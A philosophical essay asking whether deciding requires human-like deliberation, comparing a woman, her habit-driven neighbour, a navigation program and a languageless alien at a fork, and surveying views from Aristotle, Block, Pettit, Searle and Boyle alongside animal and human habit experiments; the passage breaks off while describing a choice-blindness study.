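# Must a decision resemble human deliberation? Humans, aliens and artificial agents

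## The question and the terms it depends on

A decision, in the everyday sense, settles a question about what to do. People say that a voter decided, that a dog decided to chase the other ball, and that a chess program decided to give up a rook. Philosophers disagree about how much of this talk is literally true. Some hold that deciding requires something close to what a person does in weighing reasons and making up their mind. Others think human deliberation is one instance of a general kind of process, which an animal, a machine or an alien could carry out by quite different means.

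Four travellers reach the same fork in a road, and the question is which of them makes a decision. The motorway is quick unless it jams, and the coast road is slower but reliable. A woman driving home thinks about the time, remembers that a friend is waiting for her, and settles on the coast road. Her neighbour takes the coast road too, but his mind is on a quarrel at work, and when his wife asks which way he came, he has to think about it. In a third car, a navigation program estimates the travel time by each road from traffic data and selects the coast road. The fourth traveller is an imaginary alien, conscious and clever, whose species never developed language. It takes in everything it knows about both roads at once, sees which is better, and goes that way, without ever feeling that it might have gone the other way.

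Nearly everyone will agree that the woman makes a decision. Whether the other cases count depends on the definition, and there are two main candidates. The deliberation requirement is the claim that a process counts as a decision only if it resembles human deliberation. The abstract definition is the claim that a decision is any process that considers possible actions, forecasts their outcomes and chooses among the actions based on those forecasts.

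The requirement is at least as old as Aristotle, who defines choice in *The Nicomachean Ethics* as "deliberate desire of things in our own power". He says that children and other animals have will but not choice, in a chapter that one translation titles *Purpose, a mode of will, means choice after deliberation*. On the abstract definition, the program and the alien both decided. The neighbour is the doubtful case, because it isn't clear that anything in him made a forecast.

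The requirement is only a necessary condition for a decision, while the abstract definition is meant as a full account of what a decision is, so the two claims are not exact opposites. They conflict over processes that forecast and choose in ways unlike human deliberation. They can also conflict over a person who deliberates without forecasting, such as a driver who takes the coast road because she promised to and gives no thought to the consequences. Defenders of the abstract definition must either stretch "outcome" to include keeping the promise or deny that she decided.

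The question arises in several fields. Philosophers of action ask what a decision is and why people are responsible for theirs. Decision theorists ask which option an agent ought to prefer. Biologists study organisms that pursue food and avoid poison without a brain. Courts punish people and enforce contracts based on what somebody decided, and engineers who build programs that select actions want a theory of how those programs should choose.

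### What "resembles" might mean

The deliberation requirement is vague until someone says in what respect a process must resemble human deliberation. People mean at least five things by this resemblance.

Consciousness is the most obvious. The woman was aware of making up her mind and her neighbour was not. But Haggard, Mele and colleagues separate three meanings of "conscious" in *Free Will Lexicon*, a glossary for researchers applying for grants to study free will. A state may be conscious because there is something it is like to be in it, because its content is ready for use in reasoning, or because its subject is aware of being in it. The program's estimate of the travel time is ready for use by the rest of the program. That is close to the second meaning, but it leaves open whether the program feels anything.

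Other people take deliberation to mean reasoning in language. The philosopher Donald Davidson thought that only humans have the beliefs and desires that intentional action requires, because having them takes linguistic competence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency*, others would credit an animal with such states whenever doing so best explains its behaviour. The linguistic reading has difficulty with someone who pictures the two roads without using words, even silently.

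The resemblance might instead lie in step-by-step weighing, which means bringing up a consideration, setting it against another and perhaps going back. Shepherd (2014), in *Deciding as Intentional Action*, borrows from Elisabeth Camp the idea that any deliberating system must be able to recombine its representations into new thoughts, and to do so without a prompt from its surroundings. Shepherd argues that these two abilities aren't enough, because a system that recombined its representations at random would have both and would only be mind-wandering. The recombining must also serve a goal. This account includes neither words nor feelings, and a navigation program that works through a map one road segment at a time may weigh more thoroughly than the woman does.

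Responsiveness to reasons is a weaker requirement than deliberation. If the coast road had been flooded, the neighbour would have turned round regardless of the quarrel. On the standard theory of action, an act is intentional and done for a reason when the right desires, beliefs or intentions cause it in the right way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theory's defenders point out that this does not require conscious deliberation. So the neighbour could have had a reason for taking the coast road without consciously considering that reason.

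The last term is the sense that one's options are open. Hornsby (1998), in *Agents’ experience and knowledge*, calls it "the sense of alternative possibilities" and suggests that it may be unique to humans. Having this experience is separate from whether the future really is open. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, observes that the choices decision theorists study don't require the strong kind of freedom that determinism would rule out. Researchers in artificial intelligence also use decision theory, and they assume that an agent's design and inputs make its actions predictable.

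The four travellers, as described, come out like this:

| | Woman | Neighbour | Program | Alien |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conscious of choosing | yes | no | no sign of it | yes |
| Reasons in language | yes | no | no | no |
| Weighs step by step | yes | no | yes | no |
| Responds to reasons | yes | yes | disputed | yes |
| Senses that options are open | yes | no | no sign of it | no |

No two columns match, so an argument for one kind of resemblance is not an argument for the others. A proof that only conscious beings can decide would exclude the program, if it is not conscious, but not the alien. A proof that deciding requires language would exclude the alien as well. Much of the disagreement about machines and animals comes from people who defend one row of the table and then assume another without arguing for it.

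### Decision, action, agent, option

Haggard and colleagues define a choice as an act of selecting or settling on a course of action, and they allow that practical deciding may be the same thing. Practical deciding is deciding to do something, as distinct from deciding *that* something is so. In *Decision*, McCall (1987) regards deliberating and then deciding as distinctively human, or nearly so, and uses a criminal trial to distinguish the two kinds of decision. The jury makes a cognitive decision that the defendant is guilty, and the judge makes a practical decision to impose twenty years. The dispute about the four travellers concerns practical decisions.

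Deliberation is considering the features of one's options and letting those features, as reasons, lead one to a choice. Usage varies on whether deliberation is part of a decision or only comes before it. Shepherd describes a common view among philosophers of action on which a decision is the momentary act of forming an intention, and deliberation is over by then. A minority think a decision is something that happens to a person when the reasoning ends, rather than an act. Defenders of the abstract definition use "decision" for the whole process, including considering and forecasting. On the momentary view, the deliberation requirement is about a decision's history, so the same inner event would count as a decision or not depending on what led up to it.

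On the standard conception, an action is something an agent does that is intentional under at least one description. If you switch on the light and so alert a burglar you didn't know about, alerting the burglar is also your action, because you switched on the light intentionally. Actions need not follow decisions. Haggard and colleagues give the example of unlocking your own front door, which people do intentionally but typically without having chosen to, partly because they were never uncertain about it. So the neighbour certainly acted, but it remains open whether he decided to.

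Haggard and colleagues use "agent" to mean a being that acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes an agent as an entity "capable of deliberation and action", which builds the deliberation requirement, or something close to it, into the definition. The first meaning is safer, though it leaves plenty of room for dispute about what counts as an agent. Barandiaran and colleagues, whose view the encyclopedia's entry on agency describes, credit even bacteria with a minimal agency because bacteria regulate their dealings with their environment and keep themselves alive. They deny it to artificial systems, which have no metabolism to maintain, so the navigation program isn't an agent by their standard.

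An option is an action that the deciding system treats as one it could take. Schwarz explains this "could" by comparing someone who falls out of a helicopter, who will hit the ground whatever they believe or want, with a hiker at a junction, who goes left or right depending on what they believe and want and how these combine into a decision. Schwarz's own condition is stricter, since it requires that the agent really can bring the option about. If a landslide has blocked the coast road and the woman hasn't heard, driving home along it is not an option for Schwarz. But she still considered it, and that is what matters for whether she decided. The looser definition also avoids circularity, because Schwarz explains what agents can do by the decisions available to them, and here options are used to define decisions.

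Schwarz points out that the description of an option must leave out what the chooser doesn't know, and this applies on either definition. A walker unsure whether a bush bears blueberries or poisonous tutsan berries is choosing whether to eat *a berry*, even if the berry is a blueberry. Likewise, the woman's option is to take the motorway, even if there is no jam that evening.

A policy is the rule that gives a system's action for each situation and goal, however the system arrives at that action. The woman, her neighbour and the program may all follow the same policy of taking the coast road on weekday evenings when the goal is to be home by seven. Nobody could tell from the policy alone which of them had deliberated or forecast anything.

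### Expected utility

The abstract definition has a system choose "on the basis of" its forecasts, and decision theorists have a standard way of making that exact. The expected utility of an action is the value of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, added together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* writes it, for an action A with possible outcomes o, as

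EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

where the sum runs over the outcomes, P_A(o) is the probability of o given that the agent does A, and U(o) is the utility of o, a number for how good it is (on the usual reading, how much the agent prefers it). Suppose the motorway jams one evening in four. The woman gives 10 to getting home early, 0 to sitting in a jam, and 8 to the coast road's slower but certain arrival. Then:

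EU(motorway) = 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 0 = 7.5  
EU(coast road) = 1 × 8 = 8

She should take the coast road. If the 8 were a 7, she should take the motorway, even though she would still rank the three outcomes in the same order. The decision therefore depends on how much she prefers one outcome to another, as well as on the ranking. Decision theorists disagree about how to understand "given that the agent does A". The evidential school uses ordinary conditional probability, while the causal school considers what the act would bring about. Here the two agree, because one driver's choice of road is no evidence of whether the motorway jams.

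The formula doesn't specify whether anyone actually calculates expected utility. Economists sometimes use it only to predict choices, without making claims about the psychology behind them. On the "revealed preference" view popular among economists, a preference merely represents how someone chooses or is disposed to choose, whereas most philosophers take preferences to be judgments that explain choices. On the economists' reading, the neighbour may maximise expected utility every evening without thinking about traffic. Evidence that a system's behaviour fits the formula is therefore not yet evidence that it meets the abstract definition, which requires actual considering and forecasting.

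### Two ways to get it wrong

In *Troubles with Functionalism*, the philosopher Ned Block named two errors that a theory of mental states can make. A chauvinist theory denies mental properties to things that have them, and a liberal theory ascribes them to things that don't. Functionalists, who identify a mental state by its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other mental states, had accused rival theories of both errors. They argued that equating pain with a brain state is chauvinist, because a creature without a brain could have the same functional organisation. They also argued that treating a desire as just a disposition to give certain outputs for certain inputs is liberal, because it ignores what goes on inside.

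Block made both complaints against functionalism. He imagines a body that looks like yours from the outside but has tiny men in its hollow head. Each has one simple job, such as pressing a certain button when a certain light comes on and the card on the wall shows a G. Together they reproduce your functional organisation, but Block doubts that the result has a mind. Functionalists could exclude it by requiring the underlying psychology to be like ours. But that would also exclude Martians whose minds work on different principles, even if they read our novels and study our science journals, as we do theirs. Block calls that "crude human chauvinism" and concludes that no version of functionalism avoids both errors.

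The deliberation requirement risks chauvinism towards the alien at the fork, and the risk grows with each row of the table it requires. The abstract definition risks liberalism, because any device that lists actions, predicts their results and picks one would count as making a decision, perhaps even a spreadsheet that ranks routes.

How serious the second risk is depends on what kind of thing deciding is. Block's doubts are strongest about felt states such as pain. Where the tiny men carry out the operations of human psychology itself, he grants that there is good reason to credit the system with some mental states, such as remembering. If deciding is more like remembering than like being in pain, counting odd systems as deciders may not be a mistake. Both charges also assume that we can tell which things really decide. In the Martian case we have shared novels and journals as evidence, but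 Block concedes that in some versions of the story there may be no fact of the matter. We have much less evidence about the navigation program.

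## The case for requiring deliberation

By an old definition, the human being is the rational animal. McCall thinks deciding distinguishes people as much as reasoning does, and writes that Homo "may not always be rationalis, but he is always decidens".

McCall claims that deliberating and then deciding is distinctively human, but hedges that it at least separates humans and the higher animals from other creatures. These are quite different claims, since only the second includes chimpanzees, and neither establishes that a decision requires deliberation. Only humans cook and then eat, but a dog with a raw bone is still eating. To get from McCall's claim to the requirement, one would have to show that deliberating is part of what makes something a decision.

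McCall's later paper with the philosopher E. J. Lowe, *Indeterminist Free Will* (2005), comes closer to showing it. Its example is Jane, who is choosing between a vacation in Hawaii and one in Colorado. McCall and Lowe divide her deliberation into forming the set of options, evaluating them, and choosing. Evaluation matters most here because reasons don't come with weights already assigned, so Jane has to decide how much beach life and saddle sores matter before she can compare them. The philosopher Robert Nozick had made a similar point, but he thought people fix the weights only in the act of deciding. McCall and Lowe object that weights fixed so late can't help explain the decision.

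If they are right, the expected-utility formula leaves out a large part of deciding. The formula applies only once the woman at the fork has put her numbers on the outcomes. A navigation program gets its numbers from a programmer, or from a driver who ticks "fastest route". A defender of the requirement can therefore say that the program works out the consequences of somebody else's weighing. The difference is real, but Jane also draws on what already mattered to her when she sets her weights. When she worries about the price of a beach house, for example, she reminds herself that this is her only vacation in two years.

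### Pettit's two pictures

Philip Pettit's 2010 essay *Deliberation and Decision* contrasts two pictures of decision. In the decision-theoretic picture, every intentional action is a decision. The agent does something that makes sense given its beliefs and preferences, and how the action came about doesn't matter. The decision-plus-deliberation picture also requires deliberation, though Pettit allows the deliberation to stay in the background as long as it would take over when needed ("virtual control").

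Neither picture exactly matches the abstract definition. The neighbour decided, according to the decision-theoretic picture, simply because he acted intentionally, but it is unclear whether he decided under the abstract definition.

Pettit uses a robot to explain what deliberation adds. Whenever the robot believes that p and that if p then q, it comes to believe that q. For example, if it detects rain and has stored the information that rain makes the road wet, it comes to believe that the road is wet. The robot conforms to modus ponens, the rule of logic that allows this inference, but it doesn't apply the rule, because it never considers whether its premises support its conclusion. A person who wonders "does it follow that the road is wet?" does consider this. Besides her beliefs about rain and roads, she has a belief about propositions, namely that two of them imply a third.

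The same distinction applies to choice. A creature that always takes the option with the highest expected utility might only conform to the formula, because its inherited reflexes happen to fit it. Or it might store the probabilities and utilities, multiply them out and take the option with the larger total, which is enough to meet the abstract definition. Pettit's deliberator also sees a feature of an option, such as the coast road's reliability, as a reason for taking it. By that standard, the navigation program is in the same position as the robot, however good its arithmetic.

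It is less clear that a belief about propositions is what the robot lacks. In *Responses*, a set of replies to Pettit and other critics, Broome (2016) argues that such a belief never makes a process count as reasoning. He grants that someone who reasons from beliefs to a new belief may count as implicitly believing that the premises imply the conclusion. But he considers this belief incidental to reasoning, just as having two legs is incidental to having the right to vote, even though voters are human and humans have two legs.

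Broome thinks practical reasoning doesn't need a linking belief at all. Suppose you intend to raise money for famine relief, believe that running a sponsored marathon is the best means, and so come to intend to run one. The linking belief might be that if you raise the money, and the marathon is the best means, then you will run it. But you may well not believe that, since you know you don't always take the best means to your ends. And if you did believe it, it could as easily lead you to predict that you will run as to intend to. Alternatively, the linking belief might be that rationality requires you to intend the best means to what you intend. But holding that belief requires the concepts of rationality, requirement, belief and intention, and children reason about means and ends before they have these concepts.

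Broome thinks reasoning consists in following a rule. That takes more than a disposition to produce a certain answer, because the answer must also seem right to you. For an answer to seem right in his sense, you must recognise that it could be wrong and that checking it would make sense. Someone adding a long column of figures may get a total that seems right, then add the figures again and get a different one. The right total by the person's own rule is the one that would keep coming up if they repeated the sum.

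This account still excludes Pettit's robot as described, since nothing in the robot amounts to treating its conclusion as possibly mistaken. But some other machine might meet the requirement. Broome says that seeming right is not a felt state, though a feeling may go with it. A navigation program that recalculated its route and replaced its first answer when the two disagreed would have at least part of what he describes. It is harder to say whether the program would *recognise* that it might be wrong, and that is now the question, rather than whether it has beliefs about propositions.

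### Could a creature without language deliberate?

Many philosophers have denied that animals reason, often because animals don't speak. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition*, Descartes held that a rational mind requires language, and Locke held that nobody can comprehend universals without words. Pettit's doubt about animals belongs to this tradition, though he puts it more cautiously. It runs as follows:

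1. Deliberation is about options.
2. Options are ways things might be, not events.
3. Humans pick out ways things might be by means of language.
4. So it is unclear how a creature without language could deliberate.

Premise 1 follows from what "deliberation" means, but it affects what the evidence from animals can show. Most of the relevant research concerns instrumental reasoning, which means doing something that has no value in itself because one sees that it will help achieve a goal. This requires grasping only one possible state of affairs and its link to the goal, whereas deliberation requires comparing at least two options, even if one is just to do nothing. An animal could therefore reason instrumentally without deliberating.

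The second premise is also plausible. When the woman at the fork considers the two drives home, neither has happened and one never will, so she can't be considering two events. Decision theorists usually represent options in a similar way, as propositions, and Schwarz (2020) proposes a special class of "virtual" propositions as the objects of deliberation and choice. But this proposal is about how to model a rational agent, and it doesn't settle what the agent must have in its head. An agent might represent a possibility with an image or a map.

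Experiments can test whether animals represent states of affairs that aren't actual. Bernard Balleine and Anthony Dickinson reported in 1998 that rats trained to press a lever for food press it less often when feeding beforehand has made the food less desirable. If the sight of the lever alone triggered pressing, the value of the food would make no difference, so the rats seem to represent the outcome as well as the lever. In an experiment that Aaron Blaisdell and colleagues published in 2006, rats learned that a light was followed sometimes by a tone and sometimes by food. When they later heard the tone, they looked for food, as if the light must have come on, but they looked less when they had produced the tone themselves by pressing a lever. One would expect this of an animal that distinguishes a sign of food from something it has just brought about.

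Tool use provides more striking examples, but the evidence is weaker. 84J, a rhesus monkey in a troop of about a thousand, opened coconuts by carrying them to a concrete dock and throwing them down in a particular way. Carrying a coconut to a dock is of no use in itself, so 84J seems to have been thinking ahead. But the researchers who described 84J allowed that the monkey might have learned the technique by trial and error. Sceptics have offered similar explanations for nearly every famous case. For example, when an ape uses a short stick to reach a longer one, the sticks are often close together, so the ape may have dislodged the longer one by accident. Shupe (2024) accepts that some animal problem-solving may involve more than association, but argues that it is premature at best to call it insightful.

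There is decent evidence that some animals represent outcomes that aren't in front of them, but much less evidence that they compare several outcomes. In *Making sense of animals*, Susan Hurley describes a position between full deliberation and reflex. An animal may occupy what she calls "islands of practical rationality", where it has reasons for action in one setting, such as dealing with rivals, that it can't transfer to another. On her account, these reasons can be the animal's own only if it can make mistakes about them, but having them doesn't require the general ability to combine any thought with any other.

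Premise 3 is the weakest part of the argument. Even if humans use language to pick out possibilities, other creatures may do it differently. The best reason to doubt this is that philosophers understand inference mainly as applying rules to sentences, and have had no comparable theory of inference between thoughts that aren't in words. David Papineau explores the idea that means-end reasoning distinguishes humans from other animals. He takes such reasoning to involve using explicit general information, and is drawn to the view that language made this possible, though he allows that our ancestors may have pictured scenarios instead.

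Causal graphs are one rigorous alternative to sentences. A causal graph has a node for each factor and an arrow from each cause to its effects, with rules for calculating what would change if someone altered a factor. For Blaisdell's experiment, the graph would have arrows from the light to the tone and from the light to the food. If a rat produces the tone itself, the rules remove the arrow from the light to the tone, so the tone is no longer a sign of food. Pettit asked how a creature without language could represent possibilities at all, and a causal graph is one way, although nobody has found one in a rat's brain.

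One can believe in a deep divide between humans and animals without attributing it to language. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that humans and animals differ deeply in their ability to use symbols to reason about relations, that this difference affects nearly every domain of cognition, and that neither language nor culture can fully explain it. If they are right, McCall's stronger claim might be true, but premise 3 would still give the wrong reason for it.

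Pettit can retreat to a narrower claim, with some support from José Luis Bermúdez's *Thinking Without Words* (2003). Bermúdez allows that a creature without language can choose an action because of its expected consequences. But he argues that thinking about one's own thoughts requires language, because a thought has to be in words before its owner can examine it. If deliberating means asking whether a consideration really supports an option, then by his argument it requires language too. Dolphins and rhesus monkeys are awkward cases even for this narrower claim. As their performance on a difficult perceptual test becomes unreliable, they opt out in favour of an easier task with a smaller reward. They seem to keep track of how well they are doing, which is one purpose of examining one's thoughts, but perhaps they do it without having any thoughts about thoughts.

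All this concerns whether animals deliberate. Even if they don't, we need the further assumption that deciding requires deliberation to conclude that they don't decide. The language argument doesn't support that assumption, which needs a separate argument.

### Deciding as something one does

One possible source of the deliberation requirement is the common view that a decision is the momentary act of forming an intention. Shepherd lists Alfred Mele, Harry Frankfurt, Robert Kane, Hugh McCann, John Searle and Randolph Clarke among those who hold some version of it. Part of its appeal is the contrast between wanting, which comes over you, and resolving, which you do. R. Jay Wallace observes that wanting some chocolate cake very much is different from resolving to eat a piece.

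In *Sceptical Deliberations*, Chevarie-Cossette (2020) quotes a related image from J. L. Austin, in which the planning staff works out ways and means but "decision is a matter for the commander". Chevarie-Cossette adds that in a true dilemma, where the reasons favour neither side, the staff can finish its work and the question will still be open until somebody decides.

On this view, the navigation program seems to evaluate options without deciding between them. It compares two total travel times and outputs the road with the shorter one, and it does nothing further that could be called settling on that road.

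But it is hard to say what the commander does in the human case. Shepherd illustrates the problem with an example from the 1987 NBA Finals. Magic Johnson had an open shot with six seconds left, decided not to take it, and four seconds later made a hook shot from much closer in. His intention to make a hook shot guided his movements, because it specified what would count as success. But before he decided against the open shot, he could only have intended to decide *whether* to shoot. That intention favoured neither answer, so it couldn't guide him to one. A desire to do whatever was best wouldn't have solved this, because he still had to find out what was best. So it is unclear in what sense Johnson controlled what he decided, and without that control, his decision wasn't an intentional act.

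The problem strengthens the minority view that deciding is not an act. Galen Strawson calls the movement from reasons to decision, at least in most cases, a "distinctively rational reflex". Wayne Wu is open to the view that people control their deliberation and that the decision is just its automatic end. If either view is right, people have no commander, and lacking one can't disqualify the program.

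Shepherd maintains that a decision is an act and explains the agent's control over it by the skill and attention that go into deliberating. This is the act view's best argument for requiring deliberation. If an agent's control over a decision comes from the deliberation behind it, then an intention that arises without deliberation is not something the agent did, and so is not a decision.

The basketball example is a problem for the requirement because it contains so little deliberation. If Johnson's glance at the clock and the basket is enough, the requirement is easy to meet, and a program that compares two routes has arguably done more. If the glance isn't enough, Johnson didn't decide, which hardly anyone would accept. Defenders could plausibly reply that his glance drew on years of practice in weighing such situations. But then most of the deliberation happened before the decision, and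 it is no longer clear that the decision itself has to resemble deliberation.

Christine Korsgaard connects the act with its owner differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason and the Structure of Actions*, she holds that a full-fledged action must be attributable to the whole person rather than to a part, such as an especially strong desire. A person achieves this by having something like a political constitution, a set of procedures for producing actions, and by identifying with a principle of choice. Her account is partly meant to explain how we can hold people responsible for what they do. It also gives deliberation a clear purpose, since deliberation makes the choice the person's own. The navigation program has procedures too, and no desires that could override them. If it falls short of full-fledged action, that must be because it doesn't identify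 with its procedures, and identification also needs explaining before anyone can look for it in a machine.

### Searle's gap

John Searle thinks that deciding requires a particular experience. In *Rationality in Action* (2001), he describes a gap between a person's reasons and the decision they base on them. When you vote for a candidate, you are aware of your reasons, but you don't experience them as enough to make you do it. It seems to you that you could still decide otherwise. Searle contrasts this with an addict in the grip of a craving, whose desire does seem sufficient to produce the act. He thinks that rational decision is possible only where there is a gap, because reasoning would have no role if beliefs and desires simply produced the behaviour.

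The gap remains even for someone convinced that it is an illusion. A diner who believes that everything is determined can't close the menu and wait to see what he will order. Even refusing to choose is, for him, something he could do or not do. This is a good argument that humans can't deliberate in practice without treating their options as open, but it gives no reason to think that an agent must *experience* that openness in order to decide.

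Philosophers disagree about whether rational deliberation requires believing that you have real alternatives. Chevarie-Cossette counts Searle among those who think a sceptic, who believes that they never have such alternatives, can't deliberate rationally, and Pettit among those who think they can. Two of the main sources for the deliberation requirement therefore disagree on this point. Chevarie-Cossette agrees with Searle. He argues that to deliberate rationally between two courses of action, you must be able to decide rationally on one of them, and you can't rationally decide on a course that you believe you cannot take.

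That argument rules out believing that an option is closed, but it doesn't require an agent to believe, let alone feel, that the option is open. Chevarie-Cossette gives the example of James, who decides to take Oxford Street to work on the assumption that nothing is blocking it. He needn't believe that the street is clear, as long as he has no reason to think otherwise. The alien at the fork, who never has the sense that it might have gone the other way, meets this requirement if it has no view about its freedom.

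McCall and Lowe require that each of Jane's options have a corresponding brain state that would start the movement, and that each of these states remain physically possible until she decides. They conclude that no deterministic system can deliberate, because such a system can never keep more than one alternative open. Their view excludes any program that runs deterministically, such as a simple route planner, however it works inside.

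Peter van Inwagen objected that undetermined choices are a matter of chance. If God rewound the world a thousand times to just before a woman chose between lying and telling the truth, and she lied in about half the replays, it would be hard to say that she controlled the outcome. McCall and Lowe answer that Jane might choose Hawaii in 452 replays and Colorado in 548, but always for reasons she had given weight to. This shows that her choice would be intelligible either way, but it doesn't explain why she chose Hawaii rather than Colorado in a particular replay, since every replay began from the same state. They say they aim to show that this kind of free will is a consistent idea. They don't show that human brains work this way, so anyone who made physical openness a condition of deciding would have to leave it unsettled whether people ever decide.

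### Does reason change the whole mind?

Matthew Boyle's argument is the most fundamental, because it challenges the assumption that human and animal choice have a common core. In *Additive Theories of Rationality*, Boyle (2012) criticises the idea that one can first explain perception and desire as they might occur in any animal, then add reason as a separate power that monitors and regulates the results. In *Essentially Rational Animals*, he holds that reason transforms all our principal mental powers, so that human minds differ in kind from those of non-rational animals. McLear (2022) frames the choice between the two approaches as whether rationality is a capacity like others or one that radically changes how all of a person's capacities work.

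Boyle raises two problems for the additive approach, both modelled on old objections to Descartes's separation of mind and body. The interaction problem is how reason could engage in the right way with desires that are independent of it. The woman's wish to see her friend seems to present seeing her friend as worth doing, and so to be something she can act on as a reason. If it were a bare pull of the sort that draws a dog towards food, her reason could only give way to it or resist it, as an outside force. The unity problem is about who has the desire. If reason merely oversees an animal that perceives and desires, it is hard to see why the overseer should say "I want to go home" rather than "it wants to go home".

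Applied to choice, this would mean that a person does not choose by doing what a dog does and then checking the result. The abstract definition would then be mistaken in treating considering, forecasting and choosing as a process that people and dogs share, because these would be two different things with the same name.

One reply, in *Transformative Theories of Rationality*, a critique of the transformative view, starts with perception. It distinguishes using perception to gain knowledge from being able to reflect on that use. It argues that if non-rational animals don't perceive in precisely the same sense as rational animals, they don't perceive at all. Since at least some of them plainly do perceive, the transformative view must be wrong. This reply is strong for perception, but a parallel argument about choice would be weaker. It would be absurd to deny that a hawk sees a mouse, but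 someone who already accepts the deliberation requirement will find it much easier to deny that the hawk chooses which mouse to chase.

Hegarty (2025), in *Transformative Rationality and the Problem of 'Creeping Rationalism'*, raises a different objection. If reason transforms human capacities, it is hard to keep that claim from extending to capacities that biology ought to be able to explain, and Hegarty argues that attempts to set a limit fail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Darwin thought that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals was great but one of degree, and it is hard to see how Boyle's view could allow for degrees.

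According to Roessler, in *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, Boyle also concedes in more recent work that the capacity for reflection is a further accomplishment, whereas a basic kind of self-awareness belongs to the nature of the human mind. Deliberation, at least when it means stepping back to examine one's reasons, seems more like the accomplishment than the basic awareness. A human could then choose as a rational being without stepping back in this way.

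The transformative view therefore divides the four travellers differently from the deliberation requirement. The neighbour has a rational mind and was using it when he drove home, regardless of the quarrel, so he belongs with the woman. The alien may belong there too, since a rational mind need not be human. Even the program and the woman could satisfy the same definition without sharing any inner part, as a sundial and a wristwatch both tell the time. Boyle could object that "considering" an option means something different in the two cases. He would then need to identify something that both the woman and the neighbour had, but that a program lacks when it represents two roads, predicts how long each will take and selects one because of the prediction.

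## How much human deciding involves deliberation

People do many things without thinking about them, as the neighbour did when driving home. If deliberation lies behind only a small part of human choice, the deliberation requirement will exclude much of what people ordinarily call deciding. Measuring that part requires experiments, but an old argument shows without them that nobody could decide, or deliberate, before everything they do.

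### The regress

If deciding is itself an action, not every action can require a prior decision. Otherwise, before the woman could turn onto the coast road, she would have to decide to turn, and before that decide to decide, and so on without end. Thomas Hobbes thought it absurd to talk of willing to will. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), Gilbert Ryle used the regress against the theory that an act is voluntary because an inner act of will produces it. If that inner act is voluntary, it needs another act of will to produce it, and if it isn't, it is hard to see how it could make anything else voluntary. Ryle argued in the same way against the idea that acting intelligently means thinking first. People can think intelligently or stupidly, so thinking intelligently would also require thinking first.

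The standard theory of action, which Davidson set out in *Actions, Reasons, and Causes* (1963), avoids the regress. The woman's desire to see her friend and her belief about the coast road cause her to turn, but they are not actions, so we don't need to ask what made her do them.

Philosophers who think deciding is an act have to stop the regress in another way. As Shepherd explains, Mele holds that a decision is intentional partly because of an earlier intention to decide what to do. A person can acquire that intention just by noticing that a question is open. McCann thinks deciding is intentional in itself and needs no earlier intention. Shepherd objects that this makes it mysterious how anyone controls which intention they form.

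The regress therefore refutes only the combination of the two assumptions. Decisions can still require deliberation, because deliberation can start without a decision to start it. The woman, for example, may have begun thinking about the time because she saw the sign for the fork. The abstract definition must also allow that deciding depends on some things that happen without a decision, since a navigation program that had to forecast whether each forecast was worth making would never produce a route.

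### Habit and the devalued reward

Psychologists use the outcome-devaluation test, which Adams and Dickinson developed with rats, to separate habit from action guided by a goal. Balleine and Dickinson's experiment with well-fed rats and a lever used this test. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) adds that experimenters can also put rats off the food by pairing it with a drug that causes nausea, and that the lever delivers nothing during the test, so the rat can't learn by trial that pressing brings a food it no longer wants.

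After moderate training, rats press a lever less if they don't want the food it delivers. After long training they keep pressing, and psychologists conclude that the sight of the lever has come to trigger the response by itself.

A rat that presses less shows signs of forecasting, but it need not have weighed anything, so the test bears more directly on the abstract definition than on the deliberation requirement. The test also improves on the earlier example of the neighbour turning round at a flood, since a reflex could respond to the sight of water. It would be better to tell him at lunch that roadworks will close the coast road all evening. If he still takes that road after work, he is probably driving from habit.

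For years only one experiment had shown that longer training makes people's behavior more habitual. In 2009 Tricomi and colleagues trained 31 people to press keys for two snacks, some for one day and others for three, and then had them eat one of the snacks until they were full. The one-day group pressed less for that snack, while the three-day group kept pressing. De Wit and colleagues tried five times to produce habits through extra training, twice with Tricomi's task, and failed every time. In one of the other attempts, 74 students responded to signals by pressing foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists. After either two or 33 practice trials with each signal, the experimenters disconnected one wrist. The students with more practice were no worse at ignoring the signal for that wrist.

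Two other groups, Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues, repeated Tricomi's experiment and found no effect of training either. But when they sorted participants by how far each had cut back, most had barely done so, even after one day of training. They concluded that the task creates habits so fast that more training adds nothing.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many participants kept pressing simply because they still wanted the food. Someone who is full may press for a snack to eat later, or because pressing is less boring than sitting still. So the researchers used pictures of gold bars and diamonds that were worth money, and before the final test they told 107 students that one of the two would now cost them money. Of these, 71 cut back sharply on pressing for it, and most of the other 36 cut back somewhat.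 Sharp cuts were actually more common after three days of training (40 of 52 students) than after one (31 of 55).

Students who rated the two prizes more alike after the announcement also changed their behaviour less (a correlation of 0.32). Vázquez-Millán and colleagues found the same pattern when they reanalysed data from the two earlier studies, with correlations of 0.20 and 0.28. These correlations are modest, so weak devaluation may not explain all the persistence. Still, the claim that people form habits in a day now looks doubtful, because people could behave the same way while pursuing something they still want.

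People may still have many habits. The neighbour has had years of practice, while these participants had three days at most. *Investigating habits in humans with a symmetrical outcome-revaluation task* found that repetition made responses feel more automatic without making them less sensitive to their results. It suggests that a measurable effect may take weeks or months, and adds that overtraining doesn't always produce habits in animals either.

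Time pressure seems to reveal habits better than extra training does. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues describe work by Hardwick and others in which, after a goal changed, people gave habitual responses when they had to react very fast but adjusted to the new goal when they had longer to prepare. Apparently the habit was present throughout, and a slower process usually corrected it.

### Reasons for choices nobody made

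The devaluation test can show that someone acted with an outcome in view, but not that they deliberated. An obvious way to find out is to ask for their reasons, but Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* that the answers can be unreliable. They showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter then handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked why they chose it, but on three of these the experimenter used a card trick to give them the rejected photograph instead.

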